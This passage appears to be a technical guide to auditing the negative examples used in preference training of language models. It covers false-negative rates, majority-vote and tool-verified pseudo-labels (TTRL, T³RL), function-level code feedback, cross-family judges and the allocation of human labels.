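Suppose 16 of the 200 rejected responses turn out to be correct. The false-negative rate in the sample is $\hat p = 0.08$, and with $n = 200$ and $z = 1.96$ the 95% interval (in Wilson's version) is

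$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

or about 5% to 13%.

Training can sometimes go ahead despite a high false-negative rate. In pairs from a larger and a smaller model, for example, both answers to an easy question are often right. Reversed pairs, in which the rejected response is the better one, do more damage than these. If all 16 false negatives are in reversed pairs and the reversals are random, the average DPO update at the start of training still keeps its direction and 84% of its size, which is good enough to train on.

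Most pairs in one topic can be reversed even when the average across topics is low. Suppose the sample covers ten topics with 20 pairs each, and 12 of the 16 reversed pairs concern average speeds. That is 60% of the topic's pairs, with an interval of 39% to 78%, so the developer can't yet tell whether training on them would push the model the wrong way. If she reads 80 more pairs on average speeds and finds 60 reversals in all 100, the interval is 50% to 69%, and she should remove the topic or get better labels for it.

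A cautious rule is to hold back any topic whose interval includes 50%. With 20 pairs, a topic can have up to five reversals and still pass. The rule only works if the model's mistakes cluster by topic, so she should also read the reversed pairs together and look for an error they share.

Reading a sample of the negatives matters most when they come from self-scoring or voting, because neither method guarantees that the negatives are worse than the positives. With voting, the developer should also count the prompts whose only correct solution became a negative, because the overall accuracy of the negatives does not show how many there are.

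### Hiding the prompt from a classifier

A developer cannot reliably tell by reading responses whether the policy could learn to spot the corrupted ones by their surface features. To test this, she trains a small classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses without seeing the prompts, then tests it on responses to prompts that were not used in training. With 1,000 test responses, half of them rejected, a classifier that guesses will usually score between 47% and 53%.

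The meaning of a classifier's score depends on how the negatives were made. If the rejected response is a good answer to a modified question, a reader can tell it is wrong only by comparing it with the original question. A classifier that can't see the question should therefore do no better than chance, and a score of 70% would suggest that the chosen and rejected responses differ in some unintended way.

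An edited calculation such as "180 ÷ 2 = 80" is wrong whatever the question was, so a capable classifier could detect the error itself. The developer can make this less likely by giving the classifier only features that carry little meaning, such as length, punctuation, headings and counts of common words.

For a more direct test, the developer can have the model that wrote the errors reword 200 good answers without changing their meaning, then run the classifier on the results. If the classifier labels most of them as rejected, it has learned to recognise that model's writing, and she should rebuild the pairs before training. For pairs from a larger and a smaller model, she can instead run the classifier on correct answers from the smaller model. If it labels few answers as rejected in either test, that is only weak reassurance, since a large policy may pick up cues that a small classifier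 misses.

### Measuring how likely the negatives are

The average log-probability of the negatives can mislead a developer who is checking whether they are out of date, because half of them could be typical of the policy's output while the other half is text the policy would never generate.

A better check is to find the log-probability per token that 95% of the policy's own samples exceed, then count how many negatives fall below it. If more than half do, most of the set is text the policy rarely produces. The developer should then sample new negatives or choose a loss that penalises unlikely text less, such as the unlikelihood loss or Gate-DPO. Negatives from older or smaller models are the most likely to fail this check, followed by answers that another model edited. Samples from the current policy pass at first, but the developer should repeat the check in every round that reuses them.

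### Watching the chosen responses during training

Before training with DPO, the developer sets aside 200 pairs and records the policy's most likely response to each prompt. Every 50 steps or so, she measures the average log-probability of the chosen responses and of the recorded ones.

A small fall in the likelihood of the chosen responses is common and may be harmless. She should stop if it keeps falling while the recorded responses become more likely, because squeezing produces this pattern, as in the Pythia-410M experiment. The risk is greatest for negatives that are already unlikely under the policy, and for pairs that differ in only a few tokens.

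Training on votes has no fixed chosen responses, so the developer can instead track how often the samples agree, along with accuracy on about 100 questions with known answers. If agreement rises while accuracy falls, she should stop training. With one answer to each of 100 questions, she can only detect a fall of ten percentage points or more with any confidence, so she should average accuracy over several samples per question.

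### Why more votes are not enough

If an audit finds many wrong majorities, more samples will not correct those on questions that the model usually gets wrong. In their work on majority votes, Wang and colleagues also prove how many wrong majorities remain. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model's chance of being right on any question is at least $\gamma$ away from one half. With an odd number $m$ of votes, the share of wrong majorities is within

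$$e^{-2m\gamma^2}$$

of the share of questions on which the model is usually wrong. With 65 votes and $\gamma = 0.2$, this is about 0.006. If the model is usually wrong on 30% of the questions, then about 30% of the majorities will still be wrong.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a developer generally can't identify these questions without outside supervision. Their method makes training more cautious when the votes are divided, and it matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. But the method still treats a misconception as reliable if it wins nearly every vote.

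*Beyond Majority Voting* also reports that correct solutions are often in the minority on complex tasks. It addresses this by having the model reflect on its own solutions, which can correct careless mistakes but gives the model no new evidence.

### Giving verified solutions more votes

A program can supply such evidence. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, changed the way TTRL chooses its pseudo-label. Their method, T³RL, works as follows:

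1. The policy writes 64 solutions to a question.
2. For each solution, a second language model, the verifier, writes a short Python program that recomputes the answer from the question. It may use the solution as a hint.
3. An interpreter runs the program. If the output matches the solution's answer, the solution counts as verified.
4. Each verified solution gets five votes and every other solution gets one. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label.
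5. Training continues as in TTRL.

An answer that appears in $n$ solutions, $v$ of them verified, therefore gets $n + 4v$ votes. In the round-trip question, suppose 30 of the 64 solutions give 50 because they average the two speeds, 18 give the correct answer of 48, and the rest are scattered across other answers. Plain voting picks 50. If the verifier confirms four of the 30 solutions and 12 of the 18, then 50 gets 46 votes and 48 gets 66, so the solutions that give 50 now become negatives.

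How much this can help a correct minority answer depends on the verifier's accuracy, which Liao and colleagues measured at 73.2% for their 1.5B model. If the verifier were equally accurate on correct and incorrect solutions, each correct solution would get 3.9 votes on average and each incorrect one 2.1. The correct answer would then usually win only if it appeared at least 53% as often as the most common wrong answer.

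They compared T³RL with TTRL on five models. Each cell shows accuracy after TTRL, then after T³RL:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8% → 20.8% | 48.9% → 50.9% | 73.0% → 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.5% → 4.1% | 28.6% → 30.7% | 63.2% → 65.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4% → 40.0% | 71.7% → 74.2% | 88.4% → 89.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 7.5% → 8.3% | 16.9% → 19.9% | 40.0% → 42.2% |
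| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.3% → 17.1% | 31.3% → 34.2% | 61.6% → 63.3% |

T³RL did better in all 15 comparisons, and that consistency is more convincing than any single result. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs, and the largest, five points on AIME, equals one and a half problems.

### How many wrong majorities verification corrects

Liao and colleagues found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. But verification changed the majority answer least often on the hardest test, AIME 2024, where it did so on 5.4% of questions, compared with 10.75% on AMC and 12.87% on MATH-500. When Zuo and colleagues trained a 7B model with TTRL, its majority answer was initially wrong on 63% of the AIME questions. If the smaller models in the verification experiments were wrong at least as often, verification left most of their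 wrong majority answers on AIME unchanged. Some of the changes may also have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Yu, He and colleagues achieved almost the same gain on AIME as T³RL without outside evidence, just by giving small majorities no extra weight. On MATH-500, their change worked slightly better than T³RL. T³RL's gains may therefore not come only from correcting majority answers.

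Running the code seems to help. On AIME, a 1.5B verifier that judged solutions without running anything raised this model to 18.3%, and adding code execution raised it to 20.8%. With a 7B verifier, the model reached 20.0% without execution and 21.7% with it. The 1.5B verifier solves only 1.7% of AIME problems itself, so it is unlikely to have passed on much mathematical knowledge. When the policy acted as its own verifier, it reached 16.7%, less than one point above TTRL.

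The extra checks don't have to increase the number of tokens used in training. With 16 samples per question instead of 64, T³RL still reached 20.0% on AIME and used about 60% fewer tokens than TTRL, even counting the verifier's tokens.

T³RL uses no answer key for its training labels, though Liao and colleagues compared different vote weights on benchmarks with known answers. The exact weight mattered little, and two votes for a verified solution worked nearly as well as five. Ignoring all unverified solutions was less reliable, because the verifier rejects some correct ones.

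### Programs that run and prove nothing

A verifier can be too weak to help. With a 0.5B verifier and a 0.5B policy, the average score over the three benchmarks was 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for TTRL. Some of the verifier's programs had errors and did not run. Others contained no calculation and printed the answer from the solution, so running them confirmed that answer without checking it. A developer can catch many of these problems by rejecting programs that print a fixed value and by testing the verifier on solutions known to be wrong.

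A harder case is a program that calculates something other than what the question asks. For the round trip, the verifier could write `print((60 + 40) / 2)`. The program runs without errors and prints 50, but the interpreter only guarantees that the arithmetic is right. If the verifier makes this mistake every time, each of the 30 wrong solutions gets five votes and each correct solution gets one.

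Liao and colleagues trained a 1.5B-parameter model on logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The verifier translated each solution into logical constraints, and the Z3 solver checked them. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5%, whereas training with TTRL lowered it to 48.6%.

In one puzzle, A says "B is a knave" and B says "A and I are different". B's statement should become the constraint that B is a knight exactly when A and B differ, which makes A the knave. If the verifier instead writes only that A and B differ, this treats B's statement as true. The solver then also accepts the wrong solution, in which A is the knight, without reporting an error.

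Tools can also help a judge score responses or individual steps. In *T1*, Kang and colleagues (2026) report that tools improved verification by both reward models and models that write critiques. The same limit applies, because a model still decides what to calculate.

### Finding the function that fails

Code is easier to check than most text because a developer can run it. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) runs code to find negatives inside a program. The method still needs labels, since it starts from problems that already have a reference solution and tests.

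A 32B language model rewrites each reference solution as several functions and suggests test inputs for each. Running the reference functions on these inputs gives the expected outputs. The policy writes eight versions of the program with the same functions. To test one of the policy's functions, the developer inserts it into the reference program and runs the tests. A function that fails becomes a negative, even if the functions around it are correct.

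The loss combines a KTO term for the whole program with one for each tested function. If one of four functions is wrong, the function-level terms reward the other three and penalise only the faulty one.

The labels were good at locating faults. Nechnech and colleagues replaced the functions labelled as wrong in failed programs with the reference versions and reran the original tests. This repaired 74.9% of the programs. Replacing the same number of functions at random repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions labelled as correct repaired 1.2%.

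The effect on the trained models was smaller. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct scored 11.5% on BigCodeBench Hard after KTO on whole programs and 12.8% with function-level labels, a difference of two of the benchmark's 148 problems. On LiveCodeBench, the score rose from 11.6% to 12.7%. The model did better with function-level labels on both benchmarks in three runs with different random seeds, so the gain is probably real.

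The policy's own programs made slightly better training data than another model's. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct scored 12.8% on BigCodeBench Hard and 13.1% on LiveCodeBench after learning from its own programs, compared with 12.2% and 12.7% after learning from programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct. These differences amount to about one problem on each benchmark.

Tests miss errors that their inputs do not expose. Nechnech and colleagues made small, deliberate changes to the reference functions, and the tests detected 92.6% of them. One error the tests missed was in a task about matching left and right shoes. The function checked whether all the sizes were different instead of whether the left sizes matched the right ones, but it passed because its only test used empty lists. The whole program still failed its tests, which is a good reason to keep labels for both individual functions and whole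 programs.

Without a reference solution, a developer can still reject programs that crash. She could also use the policy to write the tests, but if its programs are based on a wrong interpretation of the task, its tests will probably be too.

### A judge from another model family

A judge with different training may detect errors that the policy misses, and it can assess responses that no program can check. But a judge from another model family is not necessarily accurate. Nechnech and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini functions with their tests and asked whether each function would pass. Its predictions matched the actual result for 94.1% of the failing functions but only 52.2% of the passing ones. Using these predictions as labels would therefore have turned nearly half of the working functions into false negatives.

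Training on these labels lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct's score on BigCodeBench Hard from 10.1% to 9.5%. This drop would have been hard to predict from the judge's overall agreement of 73.2%.

Such a judge would also underestimate how many negatives are actually correct. If 30% of a set were correct, it would identify about half of those and wrongly mark a few of the others as correct, giving an estimated false-negative rate of about 20%. Before relying on a judge, a developer should measure its accuracy separately on responses known to be right and responses known to be wrong.

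Two judges are more useful if they make different mistakes. Suppose each ranks 90% of 1,000 pairs correctly, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which they agree:

| Overlap between the judges' errors | Pairs kept | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| No more than by chance | 820 | 10 (1.2%) |
| Half of each judge's errors | 900 | 50 (5.6%) |
| All errors | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |

The judges agree more often when they share more errors, so high agreement alone does not show that they are right. Model families learn from much of the same text, so a misconception common on the web may appear in all of them. CREAM compares two versions of one model, which are likely to share even more errors.

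### Retrieved documents

For factual claims, the developer can give the judge a relevant document. If a response states that Sydney is the capital of Australia, an encyclopedia article shows that this is false, even when the policy and the judge share the mistake.

The judge should decide whether the document supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it. The response should become a negative only if the document contradicts the claim. If the judge also rejects claims that the document does not mention, many true but obscure statements will become false negatives.

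This approach fails when the document is out of date or repeats the same error, which is quite possible if the policy learned the misconception from similar pages. Documents also do little to fix reasoning errors. A judge can use an article about Australia to correct a wrong capital, but it may still average 60 and 40 after reading an article that defines average speed.

### Where to spend human labels

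A person can correct the most errors by labeling the pairs on which the judges disagree. When the judges share half their errors, they disagree on 100 of the 1,000 pairs, and the first judge is wrong on 50 of these. If the developer uses the first judge's labels, a person who checks all 100 disagreements can correct 50 wrong labels. Checking 100 random pairs would correct about ten.

But the other 50 errors are in the 900 pairs the judges agree on, so the person would never see them. These errors are also the most likely to involve a common misconception. The developer should therefore save some labels for a random sample of the agreed pairs. A sample of 60 has about a 97% chance of containing at least one of the 50 errors. If it contains none, the error rate among the agreed pairs is probably below 5%. If it contains several errors on one topic, she should read more pairs on that topic before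 training on it.

She should keep the random sample separate from the disagreements when she estimates the overall error rate, because the disagreements are harder than average. People also make mistakes, and many would answer 50 to the round-trip question at first glance, so annotators should solve each problem before they see the model's responses.
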